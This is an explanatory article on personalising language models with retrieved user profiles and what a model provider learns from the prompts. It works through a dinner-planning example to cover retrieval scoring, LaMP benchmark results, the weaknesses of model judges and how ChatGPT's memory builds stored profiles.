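# Personalising language models with retrieved user profiles, and what the model provider learns

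## What a user profile is and who can read the prompt

An assistant built on a language model, such as ChatGPT, gives everyone much the same answer to the same question unless its input contains information that distinguishes one user from another. Personalisation usually draws this information from a *user profile*, a store of records about one person such as past chats, documents, notes and stated preferences. The assistant copies the records relevant to a question into the model's input. The strongest models run on the servers of the companies that offer them, the *providers*, so the provider receives whatever goes into the input. How much it receives depends on where the profile is stored, how many records leave it and where the model runs, and the assistant's developer has some control over each.

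### The model and its input

A *large language model* is a program that continues text. It works in *tokens*, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that an English token is about four characters long and 100 tokens make about 75 words. From a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "for dinner tonight we are having", the probabilities might favour "pasta". The software around the model picks one token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's *weights*, a very large set of numbers that the developers fix by training on an enormous body of text. Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that training ends before the public uses the model. The weights stay the same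 during ordinary use, so typing a secret into a chat does not change them.

The *prompt* is the text that the model receives before it starts to answer. It holds the user's question and usually a lot of text that the user never typed, such as the app developer's instructions and the earlier turns of the conversation. The prompt and answer together have to fit into the *context window*, the model's limit on text. These windows are now very large. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* model page lists 1,050,000 tokens, of which 922,000 can be input. That is nearly 700,000 English words, enough to hold most people's notes. *Context windows*, a guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, still advises choosing what goes in with care, because accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows.

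A model has no information about a person beyond what the prompt contains, unless that person is well known enough to appear in the training text. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface through which other companies' programs send text to Claude is "stateless" by default, so the program has to send the full conversation history again with every request. A developer can write the assistant's earlier replies by hand, and the model will continue a conversation that never took place. A feature still in beta lets Anthropic keep the conversation between requests, for at most an hour after its last use. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, an explainer by Loomba and Leong (2026) for the law firm ZwillGen, describes what feels like remembering as the model being handed its notes again and again.

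When an assistant greets someone with a fact from last month, the fact came from storage outside the model. Lin separates three things that people call memory: what training left in the weights, what the current context window holds, and what the product stores externally in logs, profiles and databases. Only the external store can carry a user profile from one week to the next. Providers also sell this feature under the name *memory*, which adds to the confusion. People interviewed for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) understood it in different ways. Some thought it was an extension of the training data, and a substantial group thought it ended with the chat window. The second belief matters for privacy because someone who opens a new chat to start afresh leaves any stored records in place.

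### From records to a personalised prompt

*Retrieval-augmented generation* means that a program first searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and then adds them to the prompt, so that the model can use information its weights lack. For personalisation, the collection is one person's profile. Salemi and Zamani (2024), in *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning ...*, define a profile as a set of text documents about the user, structured or not, which she has provided or which the system has collected from her use of it. The survey by Zhang, Rossi and colleagues (2024), in *Personalization of Large Language Models*, gives the whole process as a single formula, which is easier to follow as three steps:

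$$r = A(s(x), D, k), \qquad p = J(x, r), \qquad y = M(p)$$

The user's question is $x$, and $s$ turns it into a search query. The *retrieval* step $A$ searches the user's data $D$ and returns $r$, a set of $k$ records, usually those closest in meaning to the query. $J$ joins these records and the question into a single text $p$, the *personalised prompt*, from which the model $M$ generates the answer $y$. The formula doesn't specify where each step runs. If $D$ is on a phone and $M$ is in a data centre, for example, the owner of the data centre receives $p$.

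Another way to personalise a model is to train a small set of extra weights, an *adapter*, on one user's data and attach it to the shared model. Salemi and Zamani compared the two methods on seven datasets. Retrieval improved on the unpersonalised model by 14.92% on average, adapters by 1.07%, and both together by 15.98%. Salemi and Zamani attribute the adapters' small gain mainly to how little data each user has. The tasks, such as tagging films as a given user would or writing email subject lines in her style, are quite different from the advice people ask assistants for, but the gap between the methods is wide. Retrieval also has the practical advantage that a new record takes effect at once.

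A record can also enter the prompt without the user thinking of it. In Loomba and Leong's example, a request for dinner recommendations retrieves an old note about a gluten allergy, even though the user didn't mention the allergy in the request.

### A week of dinners

Suppose that a woman asks her assistant to plan a week of dinners, and that her profile holds eight records:

1. She is vegetarian.
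2. She takes warfarin, so she must keep her vitamin K intake steady.
3. She lives in Leeds with two children.
4. Her food budget is 60 pounds a week.
5. She dislikes mushrooms.
6. She filed for divorce in March.
7. She is looking for a new job.
8. A note with her phone number.

The first five help with the menu, though of record 3 the cook needs only the children and can do without Leeds. Sixty pounds for three people comes to about £2.86 each per day, for all meals, which rules out a lot of recipes. The divorce, the job hunt and the phone number contribute nothing. (One can imagine a clumsy search picking out the divorce, since it bears on who is at home in the evening.)

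Record 2 matters because warfarin slows blood clotting by interfering with the way the body uses vitamin K. *Dietary advice for patients taking warfarin*, a leaflet from Cambridge University Hospitals, says that patients need not avoid the vitamin but should eat a consistent amount of it, because a marked rise or fall can affect their risk of clotting or bleeding. Spinach, kale, broccoli, chickpeas, soybeans, egg yolks and mature cheeses all contain it. Much of a vegetarian menu comes from that list, and the leaflet advises patients to see a doctor before turning vegetarian. An assistant without record 2 could plan a kale and chickpea stew for Monday and hardly any leafy greens until the following week, which could put her in hospital. If the assistant lacks the record about mushrooms, she can pick them out.

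Record 2 is also among the things she would least want a stranger to know, since it shows that she has a medical condition serious enough for a blood thinner. Her divorce is private too, and her phone number identifies her, but neither is needed for the menu, so a good search leaves them out. The warfarin is needed, so a filter that removed everything sensitive from her prompt would remove one of its most useful records.

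### Who can read what

The simplest arrangement for the user is for the provider to store the profile, as ChatGPT's memory does. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) shows that these entries can go well beyond names and dates, with one recording a user's fear of failure over career decisions. The provider holds all eight records, whether or not a question calls for them, and searches them on its own machines.

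In the second arrangement, the device stores the profile, searches it locally and sends only extracts. OpenClaw, an assistant program that people run on their own computers, is a working example. OpenClaw's *Where things live on disk* states that memory files stay on the user's machine by default, while messages to a model provider go to that provider's servers. *Ask in the Crowd* (2026) points out that hosted models need the prompt verbatim, so the provider receives the exact text of whatever the device sends. Encrypting the connection keeps eavesdroppers out, but the provider's servers must decrypt the text before running the model on it.

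Third, the device can send the question and no profile. The woman then gets a generic week of dinners, which may include mushrooms. The *query-only baseline* is what the provider can infer from the question alone, and it is not always small. If she types "vegetarian dinners for three, safe with warfarin", the question itself contains three of her records.

Last, everything can stay on the device, including a *local model* small enough for a phone or laptop. *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (Salemi and Zamani, 2026) describes this as fully private, because the profile never leaves the device, but also as a real sacrifice, because such hardware cannot hold the most capable models. The paper describes that sacrifice as unavoidable for banking or legal work.

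| Arrangement | What the provider can read | What a developer's relay server can read |
|---|---|---|
| Provider stores the profile | Question, answer, all eight records | Usually no developer in between |
| Device stores the profile, sends extracts | Question, answer, records 1 to 5 if the search works well | The same |
| Device sends the question only | Question and answer | The same |
| Everything on the device | Nothing | Nothing |

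The second row makes the arrangement look slightly more private than it is, because extracts add up across requests. The menu question sends records 1 to 5. A request for help with a covering letter next week sends record 7, and a question about changing her surname sends record 6. If all of these requests come from one account, the provider may end up with most of the profile. Several mixed designs fall between the second row and the last. In some, the device disguises the extracts. In others, a local model and a *remote model* (a large one on the provider's servers) share the writing, or the remote model runs on hardware built to keep its operator from reading the data.

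The table's last column covers the many assistants whose maker is neither the user nor the model provider. For example, a small company might write a meal-planning app and rent the model. Because the interface is stateless, the company's software must assemble the entire prompt for every request, so it handles the instructions, history, records, question and answer. If the software runs on the company's own server, the company can read all of this and keep copies. If the company also stores the profiles there, it holds all eight records while the provider receives only extracts, and the woman must trust two companies, one of which she may never have heard of. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, count such third-party wrappers as part of the system when they map where personal data can escape.

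A developer can also offer an assistant without receiving its users' prompts. OpenClaw sends its foundation a daily update check with the software version and a few facts about the machine, but no prompts or messages. Its traffic to the model provider is separate. Messages sent to it through WhatsApp or Telegram still pass through the platform's servers, even if the model runs locally.

### Two meanings of privacy

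Papers on personalisation use the word "privacy" for two different protections, often without distinguishing them. One protects users from each other. A shared model trained on all customers' chats might reproduce one customer's details in an answer to another. Salemi and Zamani, in their comparison of retrieval and adapters, define a privacy violation as the model revealing one user's confidential information to another. Retrieval avoids this because each user's prompt contains only that user's records. *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) proposes a separate adapter for each user and makes the same kind of privacy claim, that users can access only the shared base model and their own history.

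The other protection is against the provider. Salemi's 2026 paper treats the server as untrusted and finds that the main risk is the personal context sent in the prompt, even if the provider never trains on it. The earlier paper counted retrieval from the user's own profile as preserving privacy, because it was concerned with keeping data from other users. The later paper calls the same technique "leaky" when the model runs on a server, and safer designs try to match its quality. A provider could keep each user's data from all the others and still hold a list of who takes warfarin, so only this second kind of protection limits what the provider learns about its customers.

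*Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) criticises other personalisation methods for exposing user data to centralised models, and proposes a second network that turns a user's profile into adapter weights. This protects the user's data from the provider only if both the adapter and the model it attaches to run somewhere the provider cannot access. If the adapter is on the provider's server, the provider still has a record of the user's habits, in the form of weights.

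Mireshghallah and Li reviewed 1,322 privacy papers from a decade of leading conferences and found that 92% dealt with either models memorising their training data or cryptographic protection against chat leaks. The figure combines the two topics, so it doesn't show how much work there is on each. Salemi's criticism is that most existing defences aim to stop a model from emitting sensitive training data, which does not protect a record that has already reached the provider in the prompt.

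## Building a profile and retrieving from it

The software that picks records for the prompt affects both the quality of the answer and the amount that leaves the device. It first has to collect the records and store them. For each question it then makes a search query, ranks the records against it and fills a template with the best few. Richardson, Kar and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating Summarization and Retrieval for Enhanced Personalization via Large Language Models*, write the steps from query to template as one expression, which in simpler letters is

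$$\text{prompt} = T\big(x,\ R(q(x), P, k)\big)$$

As before, $x$ is the question and $k$ is the number of records. $q$ is the query step, $P$ the profile, $R$ retrieval and $T$ the template.

### Collecting and storing records

Most research on this pipeline uses LaMP (Language Model Personalization), a set of test tasks in which each profile consists of things a person has already written or labelled. A journalist's profile holds her articles with their headlines, and a shopper's holds product reviews with star ratings. *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation* (Salemi, Kallumadi and Zamani, 2024) uses a version in which the average profile ranges from about 16 tweets to about 205 news articles, depending on the task. Consumer assistants gather messier material, such as chats, notes and calendar entries. ChatGPT also writes short entries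 of its own from what users type.

The eight records of the woman planning her dinners are one-line facts. In practice, she might mention taking warfarin only once, in a long chat about a dentist's appointment. If the assistant stores the whole chat, a search for her medication also retrieves details about the dentist, the tooth and the date. A one-line note may omit something useful, such as a change in her dose last week, but it puts much less of her personal information into the prompt.

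Richardson and colleagues went a step further and had a language model summarise the entire profile. The model writes a description $s$ of the user before any question arrives, and the template then includes it beside the retrieved records:

$$\text{prompt} = T\big(x,\ R(q(x), P, k),\ s\big)$$

The summarising model's instructions depended on the task. For tweets it had to describe the person's punctuation, capitalisation and tone, and for academic papers the person's research interests. Writing the summary in advance means it adds almost no delay when the user asks a question.

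The method has two drawbacks for privacy. The researchers summarised records with GPT-3.5, through OpenAI's interface, and with Vicuna, an open model that developers can run on their own hardware. An assistant that used GPT-3.5 in this way would send OpenAI a large part of the profile before the user had asked anything. A summary also merges records that a search could keep apart. If the eight records become "vegetarian mother of two, on warfarin, recently separated and looking for work", the assistant can't send the user's diet without also sending her separation. Separate summaries for food, work and family would avoid this.

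The simplest $q$ leaves the question unchanged. Salemi and colleagues remove only the fixed instructions that every question in a task shares. A model can also expand the question into likely search words, which matters when the user and the record use different words for the same thing.

### Ranking by keywords

BM25 is a scoring formula from the 1990s that search engines still use. It adds up a score for every search word $t$ that occurs in a record $d$:

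$$\text{score}(d) = \sum_{t} \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{N - n_t + 0.5}{n_t + 0.5}\right) \cdot \frac{f_{t,d}\,(k_1 + 1)}{f_{t,d} + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\dfrac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

$N$ is the number of records and $n_t$ is the number that contain the word, so the first factor gives rare words more weight. Implementations differ slightly in this factor. The second factor depends on $f_{t,d}$, the number of times the word occurs in the record. It rises with each repetition but levels off, and it is lower for a record whose length $|d|$ exceeds the average length $L$. The constants $k_1$ and $b$, typically 1.5 and 0.75, control these two effects. $k_1$ is unrelated to $k$.

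For the question "Plan a week of dinners", the search words are "plan", "week" and "dinners", since "a" and "of" are dropped. Only "week" occurs in the profile, in "Her food budget is 60 pounds a week". One record out of eight contains it, so the first factor is $\ln 6$, or 1.79. The record has 8 words against an average of 6.5, which makes the second factor 0.91. The budget record scores 1.62 and the other seven score zero, including those about warfarin and her being vegetarian.

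With $k = 5$ the software must return four more records, chosen from seven that are tied. If it breaks ties by taking the newest first, and the woman added her records in the order of their numbers, it adds her phone number, her job hunt, her divorce and the mushrooms. This is one ordinary way for an irrelevant sensitive record to reach a provider. It happens without any bug in the software, because top-$k$ retrieval returns $k$ records however badly the last ones fit. A rule that dropped records with a zero score would have left only the budget.

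Expanding the query helps somewhat. Suppose $q$ turns the question into "food diet vegetarian allergies medication budget children". The budget record now scores 3.25 because two words match, "She is vegetarian" scores 2.36, and the record about the children scores 1.73. The warfarin record still scores zero because it contains the drug's name but not the word "medication".

### Ranking by embeddings

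An *embedding* is a list of numbers, or vector, that a small neural network called an encoder computes from a text. Training gives texts on similar subjects vectors that point in similar directions. The usual encoder in this research is Contriever, which Salemi and colleagues apply to the query and the records alike. The score of a record is the dot product of the two vectors $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$, meaning that the software multiplies them number by number and adds up the results:

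$$\text{score}(d) = \mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{v} = u_1 v_1 + u_2 v_2 + \dots + u_n v_n$$

The device can encode its records once and store the vectors. It then encodes each new question and computes one dot product per record, which is little work for the few hundred records in a typical LaMP profile.

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, none with a readable meaning, but this example uses three invented ones, for food, health and home life. "Plan a week of dinners" might be (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) and the warfarin record (0.4, 0.9, 0.0). Their dot product is 0.36 + 0.18 + 0, or 0.54, so the warfarin record now has a score although it shares no word with the question. The last column of the table is for a slightly different request, "Plan a week of dinners now that it's just me and the kids", with the vector (0.8, 0.1, 0.9).

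| Record | BM25, question as typed | BM25, expanded query | Invented vector | Embeddings, question as typed | Embeddings, "just me and the kids" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Vegetarian | 0 | 2.36 | (0.9, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| 2. Warfarin, vitamin K | 0 | 0 | (0.4, 0.9, 0.0) | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| 3. Leeds, two children | 0 | 1.73 | (0.1, 0.0, 0.9) | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 4. Food budget | 1.62 | 3.25 | (0.8, 0.0, 0.4) | 0.88 | 1.00 |
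| 5. Dislikes mushrooms | 0 | 0 | (0.9, 0.0, 0.1) | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 6. Divorce | 0 | 0 | (0.0, 0.1, 0.9) | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| 7. Job hunt | 0 | 0 | (0.0, 0.0, 0.3) | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 8. Phone number | 0 | 0 | (0.0, 0.0, 0.2) | 0.08 | 0.18 |

For the first request, the top five records are 1, 4, 5, 2 and 3, which are the five that help. With $k = 4$, the children are left out and the model may plan a menu for one person. With $k = 6$, the divorce is included. For the second request, the top five are records 4, 3, 1, 6 and 5. These include the divorce but not the warfarin, because the woman mentioned her family and the divorce is about her family. A fixed minimum score doesn't solve this either. A minimum of 0.4 retrieves the right five records for the first request but includes the divorce for the second.

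The scores measure similarity of subject, not the harm that omitting a record could do. A developer can handle this separately by marking medicines and allergies as records to include with every question about food, whatever their scores. Including them with every question of any kind would send her prescription to the provider even when she asked for a birthday poem.

### Filling the template

Templates are usually plain. For the headline task in LaMP, each old article enters the prompt as its headline, the words "is the title for" and the article's text, and the new article follows at the end. Salemi and colleagues also put a date in front of each record. For the first version of the woman's question, with $k = 5$, a template might produce this:

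> Use these notes about the user where they help. She is vegetarian. Her food budget is 60 pounds a week. She dislikes mushrooms. She takes warfarin, so she must keep her vitamin K intake steady. She lives in Leeds with two children. Plan a week of dinners.

The model continues this text with a menu. A provider that runs the model receives the whole paragraph, including Leeds, because retrieval returns whole records and the record that mentions the children also mentions the city. If the assistant had stored these facts as two records, the search could have returned only the one about the children.

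### How LaMP scores an answer

LaMP has seven tasks. In three, the model chooses a label: which of two papers a researcher would cite, which of 15 tags a user would give a film, or how many stars a shopper would give a product. In the other four, it writes a news headline, the title of a scholarly paper, or the subject line of an email, or rewords a tweet in the user's style. The correct answer is what the person actually chose or wrote. Most later studies leave out the email task because its data are private.

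Accuracy serves for the citations and the film tags, and for the stars the average distance from the user's rating. For the written tasks LaMP uses ROUGE, which counts shared words. If the answer has $a$ words, the user's own text has $b$ words and $m$ words match, then in its usual form

$$\text{ROUGE-1} = \frac{2m}{a + b}$$

ROUGE-L replaces $m$ with the length of the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts.

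Word overlap is a poor measure of whether an answer suits someone. Suppose the woman's choice for Monday was "lentil soup with carrots, no mushrooms". The answer "lentil soup with carrots and mushrooms" matches five words out of six and scores 0.83 on both measures. The answer "a carrot and red lentil broth" matches only "lentil" and scores 0.17, although she would enjoy it. ROUGE works better for its original purpose, comparing summaries, because their wording varies less. It also works tolerably for headlines in a journalist's own style. It is close to useless for advice, since two good answers may share hardly any phrases.

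### What makes a record useful

Nobody has labelled which of a user's records is the right one for a given question, so a developer can't train a retriever the way search engines do. Salemi and colleagues trained theirs on the quality of the resulting answers. In one method the retriever picks a record $d$, the model $M$ answers with that record in the prompt, and the reward is

$$\text{reward}(d) = \text{Eval}\big(y,\ M(T(x,[d]))\big) - \text{Eval}\big(y,\ M(T(x,[d_0]))\big)$$

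where $y$ is what the user actually wrote, $d_0$ is the record that the untrained retriever would have picked, and Eval is the task's own metric. If the new record leads to a better answer than the old one, training makes the retriever more likely to pick it again. In the other method the model answers once with each of the 16 top-ranked records in turn, and the retriever learns to rank them in line with the scores of those answers. Applied to the dinners, $y$ could be a menu that the woman had corrected and approved. Adding the warfarin record would bring the model's menu closer to hers, adding the phone number would not, and the retriever would learn the difference.

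Training the retrievers gave uneven results with an 11-billion-parameter language model from 2022. The first method raised accuracy on the citation task from 0.636 for plain Contriever to 0.655, but lowered ROUGE-1 for email subjects from 0.401 to 0.394. A further model worked better by choosing among six options for each question: the two trained retrievers, BM25, plain Contriever, the most recent records and no records at all. The best version beat the language model without a profile by between 1.0% and 33.8%, depending on the task, and by 15.3% on average. The 33.8% gain was for choosing between two citations, where the language model without a profile scored 0.502, about the same as random guessing.

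Using no records at all gave the best result, or tied for it, on between 8.5% and 18.4% of questions. On those questions, users could have kept their profiles private without getting a worse result. However, the best-performing version made its choice after the model had answered with every candidate prompt, so a remote provider would have received the records that all five retrievers picked. Another version chose before the model answered and did slightly worse on most tasks.

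Wu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Role of User Profile*, tested which parts of a record improve personalisation. Giving a small model other people's records that matched the question's topic lowered performance on four of six tasks, whereas topic matching within the user's own records helped on almost all of them. They then separated each record into the input (a news article, for instance) and the user's response to it (the headline). Most of the benefit came from the responses. With responses alone, ROUGE-1 for headlines rose from 0.182 to 0.188, and the F1 score for film tags, which balances misses against false alarms, rose from 0.571 to 0.626. Star ratings were the exception, because "four stars" means little without the review.

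Some of that gain came from fitting more records into a 512-token limit, which current models no longer have. The finding still suggests that developers should store what the user decided and leave out the surrounding conversation. Wu and colleagues also found that putting the most relevant record first gave the best result on four of six tasks. Headlines, for example, scored 0.161 in that order and 0.152 in reverse. They tested only small models, of at most 7 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether position matters as much in a model with a million-token window.

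Richardson and colleagues' summaries, from the same early period, helped most with citations, possibly because a researcher's interests fit into a paragraph. On that task, one retrieved record plus a GPT-3.5 summary reached an accuracy of 0.743, the summary alone reached 0.738, and four records without a summary reached 0.709. On headlines, one record plus the summary did worse than four records (0.181 against 0.188), and on paper titles and tweets there was no real difference.

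Yuan, Du and colleagues (2026) criticise plain retrieval in *Optimizing User Profiles via Contextual Bandits for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Personalization*, arguing that a record's relevance to the question is an unreliable guide to its usefulness. In their example, a user wants relaxing films for Friday night. One record mentions Friday night but shows a taste for suspense, so it ranks high and misleads the model. A second, about wanting to unwind, shares no keywords with the request but helps. A third looks useful by itself but mentions young children, and the model does worse with the second and third together than with the second alone. Ranking records one by one can't detect this interference.

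PURPLE, the system from Yuan and colleagues, takes 20 candidates from Contriever and picks five of them as a group, in order. In training, it samples 32 such groups for each question and rewards each group according to the probability the language model assigns to the user's real text when that group is in the prompt. This reward carries more information than a right-or-wrong score, but it requires reference texts from users. Yuan and colleagues also trained the system separately for each task.

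The measured gain is smaller than one would expect from the argument. With Llama-3-70B, PURPLE scored 72.2% on citations against 71.2% for plain Contriever, 57.0% against 56.6% on film tags, and 37.3 against 36.5 in ROUGE-1 on tweets. People noticed more of a difference, preferring PURPLE's tweets to those of another recent ranking method in 57.2% of 250 blind comparisons. This fits Yuan and colleagues' remark that word overlap misses voice and informal phrasing. Raising the number of records from 5 to 10 or 15 made the tweets slightly worse.

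In September 2026, Liu, Qiu and colleagues reran these methods with a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, in *Less Is Personal*. PURPLE beat plain Contriever on the main metric in five of six tasks, for example by 52.1% to 49.8% on film tags. It lost on paper titles, with a ROUGE-1 of 45.3 against 46.1. The paper's own method, which can stop adding records at any point or send none, came first on all six tasks, with 53.9% on film tags.

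### How much a profile improves the answer

Comparisons between retrievers don't show what the profile itself is worth. For that one needs the same model without a profile, and Wang, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Isolated Behaviors*, provide it for six LaMP tasks with Qwen2.5-7B:

| Task and metric | No profile | Most recent records | BM25 | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations (accuracy) | 0.464 | 0.504 | 0.504 | 0.529 |
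| Film tags (accuracy) | 0.366 | 0.449 | 0.453 | 0.490 |
| Star ratings (mean error, lower is better) | 0.498 | 0.456 | 0.495 | 0.414 |
| Headlines (ROUGE-1) | 0.145 | 0.167 | 0.170 | 0.171 |
| Paper titles (ROUGE-1) | 0.441 | 0.461 | 0.463 | 0.465 |
| Tweets (ROUGE-1) | 0.448 | 0.418 | 0.464 | 0.462 |

Retrieving records with embeddings improved on using no profile in every task, by 34% on film tags but only 3% on tweets. Retrieving the most recent records gave worse results on tweets than using no profile. Wang and colleagues' own system did better than any of these on every task (0.535 on tweets), but it compresses the user's history into vectors and feeds them directly into the model. That requires control of the model, so it doesn't work through a provider's text interface.

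Gains on long texts once looked larger. *LongLaMP* (2024), a companion benchmark for abstracts, reviews and similar writing, recorded average gains of 30.21% in ROUGE-1 and 47.5% in ROUGE-L. Both metrics measure overlap with what the user wrote, so imitating the user's style can raise the scores, even though that imitation doesn't help someone who wants a meal plan.

Salemi and Zamani (2025), in *LaMP-QA*, built a benchmark that comes closer to what people ask assistants. It has questions in three categories: arts and entertainment, lifestyle and personal development, and society and culture. The profile consists of the user's earlier questions, on average between 112 and 159 of them in the test sets. Each question comes with a list of the things that this particular user wanted covered, drawn from a longer account of the question that the model never sees. Such a list is a *rubric*. A second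 language model, the *judge*, gives the answer 0, 1 or 2 points for each of the $m$ items, and the final score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{r_i}{2}$$

where $r_i$ is the number of points for item $i$. The 2025 experiments found improvements of up to 39% from adding the profile.

Newer results are less favourable to plain retrieval. In September 2026, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues tested four models on LaMP-QA in *Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization*. With plain retrieval, the prompt included the ten records that Contriever ranked closest to the question. The last column shows results for their own training method.

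| Model | Average: no profile | Average: plain retrieval | Lifestyle: no profile | Lifestyle: plain retrieval | Average: trained with rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 0.350 | 0.405 | 0.403 | 0.426 | 0.526 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.422 | 0.428 | 0.465 | 0.444 | 0.536 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.443 | 0.450 | 0.487 | 0.469 | 0.566 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.501 | 0.518 | 0.587 | 0.535 | 0.618 |

Retrieving ten records raised the average scores of the three Qwen models by between 1% and 3%. In the lifestyle category, which is the closest to planning dinners, it lowered the scores of all three, with a 9% drop for Qwen3-4B. The provider of such an assistant would have received ten of the user's past questions, and the answer would have been worse.

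Qiu and colleagues change this by training one copy of a model to match another copy's word-by-word predictions. Both see the question and the profile, but only the copy being matched sees the rubric. After training, the trained copy scored 23% to 50% above the original model answering without a profile. The gain disappeared when the researchers shuffled the rubrics so that each question had someone else's, so the model wasn't simply learning to write longer or fuller answers. It is harder to say how much of the gain depends on the profile, because the main comparison doesn't include the trained model answering without one.

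The hosted models behind most assistants are far larger than all four of these models and may use a profile better. A LaMP-QA profile also contains only old questions, so a model has to infer what someone cares about. A record such as "takes warfarin" states a constraint, and probably affects a menu much more than the average old question does. If so, that is a reason to prefer a few stated facts to a long history. The facts would also expose less about the user.

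### The trouble with model judges

A rubric avoids ROUGE's worst fault, since the carrot and lentil broth would now pass, but it has other faults. Suppose the woman's rubric checks whether a menu is vegetarian, steady in vitamin K, enough for three people, and within budget. A menu that fails only on vitamin K scores 0.75, and so does one that fails only because it costs 70 pounds. Both failures lower the average equally, although only the vitamin K failure is dangerous, so a developer who tests an assistant for health questions should look at each item separately.

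The judge may also be unreliable. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (2025) tested nine versions of a judging model's instructions and found that the order of their parts affected the evaluations, differently for different models. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) collected 1.3 million human preferences between pairs of long answers. They tested model judges for position and length bias, and found the judges vulnerable to adversarial changes. Simple linear models using nine measurable qualities of an answer did about as well as the best model judges and gave verdicts that are much easier to explain.

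Comparisons within one study, such as Qiu and colleagues' table, hold up fairly well under these objections because the same judge scored every row with the same instructions. Small gaps, such as the 1% to 3% from plain retrieval, deserve less trust. In *CoPA*, Su, Liu and colleagues object that most tests of personalisation rely on surface similarity or on criteria that researchers made up by hand. They instead looked for cases where a person's choice went against the community's favourite, and used them to derive six factors for scoring answers, with 1,985 user profiles for testing. The dislike of mushrooms is the kind of preference that sets a person apart, whereas most people would like a cheap menu.

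### When personalisation makes answers worse

The lifestyle scores show a profile distracting a model. There is evidence of a more serious problem in health information, where a model may get more facts wrong when it tailors its explanations. In *RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), 50 people without medical training read summaries of medical research. Each person read three written by experts and three that GPT-5.2 wrote after the reader had asked it at least three questions about the research. Readers understood the personalised summaries better, scoring 9.83 on average against 9.03 for the expert ones. Of the 50 readers, 27 did better with the personalised summaries and 13 did worse. Those summaries also differed in length and style and always came last, so personalisation may not account for the whole gain.

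Chan and colleagues then had five models write summaries with and without the readers' survey answers about their health knowledge, interests and background. With the survey answers in the prompt, GPT-5.2 covered 55% of the explanations that readers had wanted, up from 33%. But the share of its explanatory claims supported by excerpts from PubMed, the database of medical papers, fell from 64% to 51%. This share also fell for the other four models. Part of the fall may be an artefact, because each claim was checked against only five excerpts, which may not support it even if it is true. GPT-5.2 was also the judge, though medical annotators checked its verdicts. Even so, a fall in every model is hard to explain by the measurement alone.

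The form of the profile mattered too. When the prompt presented the survey answers as a first-person life story, 6.5% of the summaries by the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, introduced or strengthened a biased view of some group. None of its summaries did so when the prompt gave the same facts as a plain list, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 produced no such summaries with either form. The woman's eight records are already close to a plain list, which seems the safer way to store them.

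Another variant retrieved records from other people with similar profiles and put their survey data into the prompt. This removes the protection between users that retrieval from one's own profile offers, and it did not improve coverage. GPT-5.2 covered 50.5% of the explanations readers wanted, whether it used a similar stranger's record or the reader's own. With the full survey answers and no retrieval, it covered 55%.

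Readers rated the personalised summaries higher on all nine qualities they were asked about, including how accurate the summaries seemed, but these ratings had almost no correlation with how much the readers had understood. A developer who relies on users' ratings to decide whether a profile helps may therefore miss the errors that matter. For example, the woman could give her menu the highest rating without noticing that its vitamin K swings from one day to the next.

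## What stored profiles of real users contain

The eight records of the woman planning her dinners are short and accurate, but real profiles may be long and inaccurate, depending on the software that writes them. In ChatGPT, OpenAI's model writes nearly all of each profile. Two audits, *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* and *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* by Zaman and Hoque (2026), examined these profiles in data that users had donated.

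### How ChatGPT writes its memory

OpenAI started testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024 and launched it that April. The first version, *saved memories*, is a list of short statements that later chats can draw on. When a message contains something that looks useful for later, the model sends a sentence such as "User is vegetarian" to an internal tool called "bio", which stores it and returns a confirmation. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), users could ask for an entry or let ChatGPT pick up details by itself. OpenAI also wrote that it was steering ChatGPT away from saving sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asked.

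Saved memories go out of date. The entry about the woman's job hunt could stay on the list long after she had found a job. In April 2025 OpenAI therefore let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past chats as well as the list. A background process that OpenAI calls *dreaming* goes through many conversations and writes memories from them without anyone asking. The list therefore no longer showed everything that could shape an answer.

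In June 2026 OpenAI released a much more capable version of dreaming. OpenAI's *Dreaming* gives the example of a planned trip to Singapore, which the system rewrites as a past trip after the date passes. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the new profile as continuous prose under headings such as work, hobbies and travel. It also reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, success at recalling facts about the user rose from 41.5% with the 2024 system to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. The new system succeeds on 75.1% of questions where the passage of time matters.

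Users can read a summary of this profile and correct it. They can also tell ChatGPT not to mention a topic again, which makes it bring the topic up less often but leaves the original chat in place. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary can omit details, and the profile may also draw on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. The profile could therefore contain facts that the user never typed into a chat. The page also warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if users share it. Some users can still switch back to the older list.

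A profile written as continuous prose, like the summaries Richardson and colleagues tested, merges facts that a list keeps apart, such as the woman's budget and her separation. The provider already holds this information, so it learns nothing new from the merged version. The merging matters more if she copies the profile into another assistant, or if the model mentions her divorce in a menu.

### How Claude and Gemini differ

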